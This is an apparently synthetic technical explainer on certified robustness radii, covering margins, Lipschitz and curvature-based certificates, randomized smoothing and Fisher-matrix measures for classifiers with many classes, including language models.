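# Certified robustness radii for multi-class classifiers and language models

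## What is a certified radius, and why does the number of classes matter?

A certified radius is a proven distance around an input within which no change to that input can alter a model's output. Researchers compute such radii mostly for classifiers, which assign every input one label from a fixed list, for example by labeling a scanned image with the digit it shows. The need for proofs goes back to 2013, when two groups independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a neural network change its answer (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Such a change is called a perturbation, and the altered input that fools the model is called an adversarial example.

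A language model is also a classifier at each step. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. If the software always picks the most probable token, that token is the predicted label. The vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens. Researchers developed the mathematics of certified radii on image datasets with ten or a thousand labels, and some of the best-known formulas are simplest with two labels.

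### Scores, margins and distances

A typical classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. The margin against a rival class is the top class's logit minus the rival's, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin stays positive.

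A certified radius means little unless the distance it uses is named, because the size of a change depends on how it is measured. The l2 distance is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it allows every coordinate to change slightly at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01 but an l2 distance of about 3.9.

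Text needs a different measure of distance, because adding 0.01 to a word is meaningless. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or tokens needed to turn one string into another. For example, "cat" is one character edit from "cart".

### Robust radius and certified radius

The robust radius is the exact distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different output. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) sets it to zero when the model misclassifies the original input, a common convention in work that scores models on labelled data. The exact value is usually infeasible to compute for deep networks. Deciding whether a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero) is robust within a given distance is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst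 case. Researchers therefore compute a certified radius instead, which is a proven lower bound on the robust radius.

A certificate is sound if it never gives a radius larger than the robust radius. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returns zero is sound. A certificate should also be tight, which means that nobody can prove a larger radius from the same information. Even a tight certificate may give a radius far smaller than a particular network's robust radius, because the network may have helpful structure that the certificate ignores.

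Published formulas are sometimes unsound. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a two-class counterexample to a formula meant to limit how much a perturbation can raise the model's loss, the penalty that training minimises. The formula certifies that perturbations within a radius of 0.0299 raise the loss by at most 0.0001, but a perturbation of size 0.01 raises it by 0.0023.

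Some certificates are deterministic, so the radius is always valid if the method is sound. Others rely on random sampling and can be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses, which Cohen and colleagues mostly set to 0.1%. This is the chance that an unrepresentative sample produces an invalid radius, not the share of perturbations inside the radius that succeed. When the radius is valid, no perturbation inside it changes the prediction.

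An attack searches for an adversarial example, and any example it finds sets an upper bound on the robust radius. If an attack changes the output at distance 1.5, the robust radius is at most 1.5. If it finds nothing, a different search might still succeed. The bound from a weak attack can be far too high. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack on the image network GoogLeNet that needed perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's l2 length, where an older attack needed 4.7%. The older attack therefore made the network look about 25 times more robust than DeepFool did. The robustness of published defences has been overestimated in the same way. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a test of 49 of them against a stronger set of attacks, in which measured robustness fell below the reported figure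 in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight.

Researchers score a whole model by its certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The definition requires correctness because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a confident but wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, with a model that classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3.0, their best certified accuracy was 12%.

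### The exact radius of a linear classifier

For one family of models the robust radius takes a few lines of arithmetic. A linear classifier gives each class j a weight vector w_j, and the logit is the sum of the input's coordinates multiplied by those weights, plus a constant if the model has one. Take three classes, no constants, and the input (2, 0):

| Class | Weights | Logit | Probability | Margin of A over it | Length of w_A minus its weights | Distance to the boundary |
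|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 6 | 87.9% | – | – | – |
| B | (2, 4) | 4 | 11.9% | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2% | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |

The model predicts A. Moving the input by one unit can reduce A's margin over a rival j by at most the l2 length of w_A − w_j, and a step directly against that vector achieves the full reduction. The distance to the boundary with j is therefore the margin divided by that length. Any rival can take over, so the robust radius for a predicted class y is the smallest of these distances:

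radius = minimum over all j ≠ y of (logit of y − logit of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

Here the radius is 1.2, and class C determines it. Moving the input 1.2 units to (1.28, −0.96) gives A and C the same logit, 0, while B's logit drops to −1.28. B is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability, but it cannot overtake A within this distance. C has a probability of only one in 460, but A's margin over C can shrink five times as fast as its margin over B. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where A wins as a solid with flat faces, and the radius as the distance to the closest face. That face is guaranteed to belong to the runner-up only if all the weight differences have the same length.

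Considering only the runner-up would give a radius of 2, which is unsound. Dividing the smallest margin by the largest weight difference gives 2/5 = 0.4, which is sound but only a third of the true radius. For l-infinity changes, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows that the sum of the absolute weight differences replaces the l2 length in the formula. The nearest rival is still C, now at 6/7, or about 0.86.

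### Radii in input space, in feature space and in edits

The linear case applies to the last layer of most deep classifiers, including language models, because that layer is a linear classifier. Its inputs are the features, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the original input. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate an exact radius in feature space, even when every other token in a vocabulary is a rival. Each rival takes one subtraction and one division once the lengths of the differences between weight vectors are known.

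A feature-space radius does not by itself give a radius for the original input, because the earlier layers can turn a minute change in the input into a huge change in the features. A Lipschitz constant for those layers, the largest factor by which they can stretch a change, lets us convert one radius to the other. Khan and colleagues prove the conversion in two lines. Suppose the last layer's prediction stays the same for every feature change up to ε, and the earlier layers stretch changes by a factor of at most L. Then an input change of at most ε/L moves the features by at most ε, so the prediction stays the same. If the 1.2 above were a feature-space radius and L were 10, the input-space radius would be 0.12.

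The bound L has to be proven for the radius to be certified. Khan and colleagues train their networks with a penalty on excessive stretching between each training image and one randomly chosen neighbour. Because neighbours that were never sampled may still violate the limit, Khan and colleagues describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified. Lowering L also does not automatically enlarge the input-space radius, because a network that stretches less packs its features closer together, so ε shrinks along with L.

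Language models also have a continuous space at the input, where the model first replaces each token with a vector in an embedding space. A radius there covers small shifts of those vectors, but a person typing a prompt cannot make such shifts, because replacing a token swaps one fixed vector for another. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) likewise describes text attacks in general as discrete operations such as insertions, deletions and synonym swaps. An edit radius is the natural measure for text because it counts these operations directly.

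### Why two classes are a special case

With two classes, the top probability determines both the other probability and the margin. If the top probability is 0.6, the other class has 0.4, and the margin is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Since there is only one other class, it is both the runner-up and the nearest rival. A class is on top exactly when it has more than half the probability, so the top class is always the majority class.

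With three or more classes, a class with more than half the probability is still certain to be on top, but a class can also be on top with far less. Suppose that one token has a probability of 1% and 990 others have 0.1% each. The top token's margin over every rival is ln 10, about 2.3, which is more than five times the margin in the two-class example, where the winner had 60%. A diffuse prediction, in which no class has more than half the probability, can therefore be either decisive or a near tie. If the top probability is 0.4, the smallest margin is about 0.025 when a single rival has 0.39, and about 6 when 600 rivals have 0.001 each. The top probability p by itself guarantees only that the smallest margin is at least ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive only when p is above one half.

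Language models often spread probability over many tokens. In an example from *Top-b* (2026), a model that reads "2+2=" gives the correct token, "4", a probability of 39.75%, and a filter that keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 90% of the probability keeps 14 of them. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions on web text, a gauge of how widely probability is spread, and found that it exceeded 5 in a non-negligible number of contexts. In natural-logarithm units, 5 is the entropy of an even choice among about 148 tokens. High entropy makes a clear majority for one token much less likely, but it does not rule out a majority, since one token could have half the probability and thousands of others could share the rest.

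Much of the work on randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input, still uses formulas and terms from the two-class case. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a classifier with any number of classes and calls its most frequent answer the majority class, but states the radius for a binary setting in which that class has at least half the votes. The standard certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues also accepts many classes, but it treats all the rivals as a single class whose share is one minus the top share. It abstains if it cannot show that the top class has more than half the votes. A class with 39.75% of the votes would therefore get no radius, however weak each rival was. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that a formula using the top two shares separately can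 still certify such a prediction.

A two-class formula can therefore fail in two ways when applied to a large vocabulary. A formula that requires a majority remains sound, but it gives no radius when the probability is spread so widely that no class has a majority. A formula that checks only the runner-up can give a radius that is too large, as it did for the input (2, 0). Neither fault can appear in a test with two classes, which leaves the question of which published formulas rely on the two-class case.

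## How do bounds on slope and curvature turn a margin into a radius?

The robust radius of a linear classifier is easy to compute because its margins fall at a constant rate as the input moves. In a deep network, the rate varies with the input. A proven bound on the rate still gives a certified radius, and a bound on how quickly the rate can grow sometimes gives a larger one. Both certificates compare the predicted class with one rival at a time, so both work for any number of classes.

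### Dividing the margin by its steepest slope

Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the margin of the predicted class y over a rival j by at most L_j × r. The number L_j is then a Lipschitz constant of that margin. A margin of 2 with a constant of 5 can't reach zero before the input has moved 2/5 = 0.4. No rival may overtake y inside the radius, so the certificate is the smallest of these quotients:

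radius = minimum over all j ≠ y of margin_j / L_j

For a linear classifier, L_j equals ‖w_y − w_j‖, and the formula gives the exact radius. For a deep network, the formula usually gives a radius smaller than the true one, because the margin rarely falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. L_j only has to bound the slope at inputs the perturbation can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko's version uses the steepest slope within a ball around the input, so the certified radius can't exceed the radius of that ball.

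Often the only known constant is a number L for the whole logit map, which guarantees that the vector of logits moves by an l2 distance of at most L × r. For this case Brau and colleagues divide the gap between the two highest logits by √2 × L. The √2 comes from a bound on how far the margin can fall. If d is the vector of changes in the logits, its length is at most L × r, and the margin over j changes by d_y − d_j. This is the dot product of d with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the margin falls by at most √2 × L × r. In the worst case the top logit falls by L × r/√2, the rival's rises by the same amount, and no other logit moves.

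The vector's other entries are all zero, so the factor is √2 whether there are ten classes or 100,000. Every pair has the same denominator, so the runner-up also has the smallest quotient. Checking only the runner-up is therefore sound when the constant covers every pair, although it gave an unsound radius for the three-class linear example with input (2, 0). *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) also gives the bound for other distances. For l-infinity changes, the factor becomes 2 because the top logit can fall by L × r while the rival's rises by the same amount.

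A shared Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius much smaller than the robust radius, which was 1.2 in the three-class example. There, the full logit map has L ≈ 6.68 and the smallest margin is 2, so the shared certificate is 2/(√2 × 6.68), or about 0.21. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector leaves every margin unchanged but lowers L to 3.87, which raises the certificate to 0.37.

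### Networks with small constants

Each layer of a network can stretch a change in its input by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the factor is the matrix's largest singular value. For ReLU and most other activation functions, it is at most 1. In an ordinary trained network, the product usually overestimates the network's sensitivity so much that the certified radius is tiny.

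A large margin does not guarantee a large radius if the network's Lipschitz constant is also large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

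Designers of such 1-Lipschitz networks often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A training penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality, but it doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A stricter method computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. Alternatively, the training algorithm can restrict its updates so that each matrix stays orthogonal.

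Training also has to account for the margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy can have certified radii that are valid but close to zero. One training method, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose logit is the runner-up's plus √2 × L × ε, where ε is the desired radius. An input is certified at radius ε exactly when the artificial class doesn't have the highest logit.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Their network passes information between neighbouring image positions by shifting some features sideways, which preserves length. It also updates orthogonal matrices directly. The table gives results for the largest versions they trained without synthetic images.

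| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.14 | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

A separate ImageNet model, trained for larger radii, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, while the earlier Lipschitz network it was compared with reached 14.2%.

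The number of classes doesn't appear in the certificate, but large margins are harder to achieve with more classes. Hu and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter version on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 30.0%, compared with 21.1% for a model of the same size trained on all 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images was also lower with all 1,000 classes, at 40.2% compared with 51.7%. Much of the loss in certified accuracy therefore comes from the harder classification task.

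A known Lipschitz constant also makes it fast to certify many predictions at once. Massena and colleagues built 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and one run of the network gives each pixel its own radius. A single perturbation has to spread its effect over all the pixels it attacks, so flipping one pixel with a radius of 0.3 and another with a radius of 0.4 takes an l2 change of at least √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. To bound how many pixels a perturbation of a given size can flip, they sort the pixels from least to most robust and add up the squared radii until the sum exceeds the square of that size. They computed certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, and measured their method as about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

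All these radii are valid only if L is a true upper bound. The power method, a common way to compute a matrix's largest singular value, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Rounding error is a related concern. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with low-precision arithmetic, which can disturb the exact orthogonality on which the constant depends.

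### Adding a limit on curvature

Dividing the margin by its steepest slope treats the margin as if it fell at that rate from the input onward. The slope at the input may be much gentler, and a curvature bound limits how quickly it can become steep.

Let m be the margin over one rival, g the length of the margin's gradient at the input (its steepest slope there), and M a bound on its curvature, so that the slope in any direction changes by at most M per unit of distance. After a distance t in a straight line, the margin falls at a rate of at most g + M × t. Adding up these rates from 0 to r gives a total fall of at most g × r + ½M × r², so

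margin after moving r ≥ m − g × r − ½M × r²

The right-hand side is positive until

r = 2m / (g + √(g² + 2Mm))

With m = 2, g = 3 and M = 4, the square root is √(9 + 16) = 5, and r = 4/8 = 0.5. At that distance the lower bound is 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0. If M is zero, the formula reduces to m/g, the linear case. The bound M has to hold at every point within the radius, so a value of M proven only within 0.3 of the input can't certify a radius larger than 0.3.

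The same numbers give a smaller certified radius if they are used only to bound the slope. The slope is at most 3 + 4R within a distance R of the input, so the first-order certificate is 2/(3 + 4R), capped at R. The best choice of R gives a radius of 0.425. The quadratic formula gives a larger radius because its slope bound grows with distance from the input, while the first-order certificate uses the maximum, 3 + 4R, throughout.

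A separate proof of a small Lipschitz constant can make the first-order certificate larger than the curvature certificate. If the slope never exceeds 3.5, the first-order radius is 2/3.5, or about 0.57, which is larger than the curvature radius of 0.5. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) prove that the curvature certificate is at least as large as a first-order radius r₀ whenever M ≤ 2(m − g × r₀)/r₀² for every rival. Both certificates are sound, so we can keep the larger radius for each rival and then take the smallest of these across all rivals.

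### Singla and Feizi's optimisation problem

Curvature certificates for deep networks began with Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They start from the exact problem for one rival. If f is the margin and x₀ the input, the closest point on the boundary solves

minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to f(x) = 0

This is hard for a deep network because a search can settle on a boundary point that isn't the closest one. Singla and Feizi therefore solve the dual problem. They pick a number η, called the multiplier, and minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² + η × f(x) over all x. The term η × f(x) is zero at every boundary point, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Each η gives a lower bound on that quantity, and they search for the η that gives the largest bound.

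The curvature bound makes the unconstrained problem solvable. Suppose the curvature of f lies between −a and b in every direction, with a and b positive. The term ½‖x − x₀‖² has a curvature of 1, so adding ηf(x) gives a curvature of at least 1 − ηa when η is positive and at least 1 + ηb when η is negative. Both bounds are nonnegative when η lies between −1/b and 1/a. The problem is then convex, so any local minimum is global and ordinary gradient methods can find it.

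Singla and Feizi call the distance from x₀ to the solution the Curvature-based Robustness Certificate, or CRC. If the solution lies on the boundary, the certificate is exact because, by duality, no boundary point is closer. The solution is then also the closest adversarial example for that rival. If the search reaches the limit on η first, the solution still has a positive margin and the certificate is only a lower bound.

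In the worked example, the margin starts at 2 with a slope of 3 and bends downward at the full rate of 4 in every direction. The best multiplier is 0.1, below the limit of 1/4, and the solution lies on the boundary at a distance of 0.5. The quadratic formula gives the exact radius for this margin, so it can't be improved.

How often real networks allow an exact answer depends on their training. Singla and Feizi tested networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth and S-shaped, on MNIST. When training did not control curvature, the solution lay on the boundary for 2.24% of test images with two layers and 0.01% with four. After they added a penalty on the curvature bound to the training loss, the shares rose to 44.17% and 19.53%. The penalty lowered accuracy from 98.77% to 98.30% with two layers, and from 98.22% to 95.24% with four.

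They also compared CRC with CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines and passes these linear bounds through the network. The table gives the mean radii over 150 correctly classified images, with a weaker penalty than in the test above.

| Layers | Curvature penalty | CROWN | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | yes | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | no | 0.246 | 0.069 |
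| 3 | yes | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | no | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | yes | 0.406 | 1.053 |

CRC gives the larger radius except on deeper networks trained without the penalty, where its radius becomes very small because the curvature bound is loose. For a two-layer network, Singla and Feizi can write the Hessian of the margin as a product of fixed weight matrices and one varying factor, the second derivative of the activation, so the bound is fairly tight. For deeper networks, they multiply the norms of successive layers, which makes the bound looser with each layer.

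Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi certify only against the class with the second-highest logit. Each certificate is sound for that pair of classes, but a class with a lower logit can have a steeper or more sharply curved margin and overtake the predicted class at a smaller distance, as class C did in the linear example. The published radii are therefore upper limits on what CRC would give against all nine other classes. A complete certificate repeats the optimisation for each of them and keeps the smallest radius.

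### Passing curvature bounds through layers

Entesari and colleagues replaced the numerical search with the quadratic formula and took the minimum over all rivals. They also found a better way to obtain M. Consider two functions in sequence, an inner one and an outer one. By the chain rule, the slope of the combination is the outer slope times the inner slope. It can change because the inner slope changes, an effect that the outer function stretches. It can also change because the inner function moves the point at which the outer slope applies. For l2 distances this gives

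combined curvature ≤ outer stretch × inner curvature + outer curvature × (inner stretch)²

If the inner function has stretch 2 and curvature 1, and the outer one has stretch 3 and curvature 0.5, their composition has a curvature of at most 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2² = 5. Applying this rule layer by layer bounds the curvature of a whole network, including one with convolutions or skip connections. When every layer is 1-Lipschitz, all the stretch factors are 1 and the bound is the sum of the layers' curvatures, so each extra layer adds to the bound instead of multiplying it.

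Anchoring the constants, which means fixing one end of every comparison at the input of interest, tightens them further. The S-shaped activation tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but if one of the two points is always 2, where the curve is nearly flat, the constant drops below 0.582. The anchored constant is enough for a certificate, which only concerns changes from one input.

Entesari and colleagues tested their curvature bound and Singla and Feizi's in the same certificate on a six-layer MNIST network, and their own bound gave larger radii. On CIFAR-10, they trained a six-layer network with a penalty on their bound, and its certified accuracy was 52.09% at a radius of 0.14 and 29.17% at 0.42. An earlier Lipschitz-based training method reached 42.73% and 12.6% with the same architecture, with slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images. The gain was smaller for a network that was already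 1-Lipschitz, where the penalty raised certified accuracy at 0.14 from 45.0% to 46.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four points.

The curvature bound can also give an upper limit on the robust radius. Along the direction of steepest descent, the margin is at most m − g × r + ½M × r². If this expression reaches zero at some distance r, an adversarial example must exist within that distance. With m = 2, g = 3 and M = 2, it reaches zero at r = 1, while the certificate is 0.56, so the robust radius lies between 0.56 and 1. With M = 4, it never reaches zero and gives no upper limit. Entesari and colleagues applied this argument to another CIFAR-10 model, which had a certified accuracy of 47.16% at radius 0.14, and proved that its true robust accuracy at that radius was at most 49.74%. An ordinary attack had already given a tighter limit of 48.46%, but the proof doesn't require a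 search for an adversarial example.

Later work has made the bounds more local and added a further derivative. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, restrict the slope and curvature of each activation to the values it can take for inputs in the region under study. If the result is still too loose, they split the region and bound each part separately. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compute the actual Hessian at the input and bound how fast it can change. If the downward curvature at the input is at most λ and the Hessian changes by at most T per unit of distance, the margin after moving r is at least

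m − g × r − ½λ × r² − (T/6) × r³

In the earlier example with m = 2 and g = 3, if λ = 1 and T = 3, the certified radius rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. The extra term helps most over short distances, because r³ shrinks faster than r². Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on a small network that controls a simulated quadrotor. At a loose tolerance, it needed about 120,000 regions and 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 regions and 320 seconds for the bound that uses only the gradient. At a tolerance ten times stricter, it still needed far fewer regions but saved only 4% of the time. They did not test classifiers, and finding the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian is much harder for an image with 150,000 values than for a controller with six inputs.

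### Why ReLU networks need other tools

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A finite curvature bound M requires the slope to change gradually, so a network whose slope has such jumps has no finite M. ReLU networks can still use first-order certificates, which require only a bound on the slope. They are also linear within each of a finite number of regions, and solvers for mixed-integer linear programs can use this structure directly. Smooth networks lack these linear pieces, so that method doesn't carry over to them. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi partly got around the lack of a curvature bound by placing a quadratic function below the margin.

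A second derivative isn't needed to bound curvature. The standard ELU activation has a continuous slope, but its second derivative jumps at zero. Entesari and colleagues bound how fast the slope changes without using the second derivative, so their method covers ELU.

For smooth activations, the curvature bound M depends directly on the activation's peak second derivative. This peak is about 0.77 for tanh. It is α/4 for softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with the formula (1/α) × ln(1 + e^(αx)), and α/2 for the related function Swish. As α grows, both softplus and Swish approach ReLU, with its sharp corner, and their curvature bounds grow without limit.

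The activation with the smallest bound doesn't necessarily resist attacks best. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied α while training image networks on adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack was highest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10, or 16 to 40 times the value for softplus with α = 1, and dropped on either side of that range. They made only one training run per setting, and measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks without certifying anything. Still, the result suggests that an activation that helps a network learn to withstand attacks may make its robustness harder to prove.

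### One bound per rival, however many there are

Margins suit models with many classes because of a cancellation. Write f_j for the logit of class j and Z for the softmax normalizer, the sum of e^(f_k) over every class k. In a comparison of two classes, Z drops out:

ln p_y − ln p_j = (f_y − ln Z) − (f_j − ln Z) = f_y − f_j

The softmax normalizer Z cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's, so the margin between two tokens, along with its slope and curvature, doesn't depend on how the model spreads probability over the other 100,000. The logarithm of a single probability contains Z, so its curvature involves every class. Radii based on the Fisher matrix measure changes in the whole distribution, so they don't have this cancellation.

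All the margins stay positive within the smallest of the individual radii, whether or not the predicted class has a majority. For example, the earlier token has a probability of 1% against 990 rivals with 0.1% each. If every margin has a slope of 3 and a curvature of at most 4, the certified radius is 0.56. With the same slope and curvature, the two-class prediction with a top probability of 60% has a radius of 0.12.

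The cost grows with the vocabulary. An exact slope for every rival takes one gradient calculation per token, and each margin needs its own curvature bound. The exact radius in feature space, ε, offers a cheaper route. Let G be the largest stretch of the earlier layers at the input, and H a bound on their curvature. An input change of size r moves the features by at most G × r + ½H × r², so no token can take over before

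r = 2ε / (G + √(G² + 2Hε))

With ε = 1.2, G = 2 and H = 5, the radius is 0.4. The vocabulary affects the radius only through ε. The result is looser than separate bounds because it assumes the features move straight towards the nearest rival at the greatest possible speed.

Usable values of L, G or H are hard to find for current language models. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. The slope of standard attention has no upper limit, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions, for example by replacing the product inside attention with a negative squared distance, but the bound for that version worsens as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. There is even less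 evidence on how the curvature certificates perform with many classes, because both Singla and Feizi, and Entesari and colleagues, tested them on datasets with only ten. For text, either method would certify only shifts in embedding space, not word changes.

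## Does the curvature of the output distribution certify a prediction?

A margin compares the predicted class with one competing class. Some researchers instead measure how far a perturbation moves the whole output distribution, since the label can't change unless the probabilities do. They usually use the KL divergence, which for small perturbations depends on the Fisher matrix. This matrix gauges sensitivity reasonably well, but a radius computed from its value at the input can exceed the robust radius. Sound radii, which never exceed the robust radius, become very small when probability is spread over many classes.

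### From KL divergence to a matrix

Let p be the distribution over classes before a perturbation and q the distribution after it. The KL divergence is the sum over all classes k of p_k × ln(p_k/q_k). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so as a function of the input change d it has its minimum at d = 0. The slope is zero at a minimum, which leaves the second-order term as the leading one:

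KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Each row of the Jacobian J is the gradient of one class's logit, so Jd lists the changes in the logits to first order. The matrix diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the product p_i × p_j in row i and column j. Multiplying out dᵀFd gives the variance of the logit changes when a class is drawn at random with probabilities p. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and the variance is zero. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses dᵀFd to penalise interventions on a model's internal activations.

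If three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a perturbation changes their logits by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the variance of the changes under those probabilities is 0.006875. The formula takes half the variance and gives a KL divergence of 0.00344, while the exact value is 0.00339. For changes ten times as large, the formula gives 0.344 and the exact value is 0.281. If those larger changes have the opposite signs, the formula still gives 0.344, but the exact value is 0.358. Neither the approximation nor the exact value is therefore a general upper bound on the other, as *Minimally Invasive Steering* also notes.

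At the unperturbed input, the formula gives the exact curvature of the KL divergence, even for a deep network. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses the matrix to find the tokens that most influence a language model's prediction, explains why. The full second derivative has another term, which contains the network's own curvature, but that term is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero at the unperturbed input. Away from this input, the slope is no longer zero, so the extra term generally contributes to the curvature.

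Researchers have applied this geometry to adversarial examples since at least 2017, when *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* used F to measure the length of any path through input space by how far the output distribution moves along it.

### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness measure

The largest value of ½dᵀFd over all perturbations d of length r is ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes λ as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It scores a model by the average of λ over a set of images, where lower is better, or by the average of 1/λ, where higher is better.

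For an image with 150,528 values, F has more than 22 billion entries. Zhang and colleagues instead use a smaller matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues but only one row and column per class. Its entry for classes i and j is √(p_i × p_j) times the dot product of the gradients of ln p_i and ln p_j. They find its largest eigenvalue with a full eigenvalue calculation, power iteration, or a search that tries many random directions and keeps the largest result. In their timing test with 10,000 classes, the full calculation took 30.3 seconds and the other two methods took about 1.3 seconds each.

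The random search can only underestimate λ, because no direction gives a value above the largest eigenvalue. In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, the average error with 1,000 random directions rose from 14% for 10 classes to 61% for 100 and 74% for 1,000, although they write that the error falls as the number of classes grows. If λ is 74% too low, a radius proportional to 1/√λ is almost twice as large as it should be. For models whose gradients are unavailable, they also offer a version that estimates slopes from small changes in the output probabilities. On a set of COVID-19 radiographs, this version gave 0.0056, while the calculation with gradients gave 5.95.

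To compare λ with actual attacks, they tested four adversarially trained image networks on samples of 500 images. One attack, PGD, takes repeated steps that increase the loss while staying within a set distance. The other, CW, searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Average λ | Average 1/λ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
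| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The average of 1/λ ranks the four networks in the same order as the CW attack. The average of λ swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, and neither average matches the order for PGD. Four networks are too few to establish a correlation. Zhang and colleagues report correlation coefficients between 0.80 and 0.95, but these compare 1/λ with a measure based on the Lipschitz constant, not with attack success.

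In a separate test, training ResNet18 on CW examples cut its average λ from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of CW attacks fell from 93.64% to 29.60%. PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of the images, so a model can look much more robust by average λ while a standard attack fools it most of the time.

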